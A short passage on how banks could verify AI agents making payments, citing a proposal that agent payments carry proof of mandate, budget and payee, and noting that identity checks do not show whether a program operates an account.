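*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a payment by an institution's agent should come with proof of the agent's mandate, its budget and the payee. If 90% of the customers with authorized software declared it with such proof, the 10,000 unavoidable flags would fall to 1,000.

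An identity check doesn't show who operates the account from day to day. A customer can pass the check and then let a program make every payment. The bank would still know whom to hold responsible for those payments, and it could apply the same limits on amounts and payees whether the customer or the program made them.
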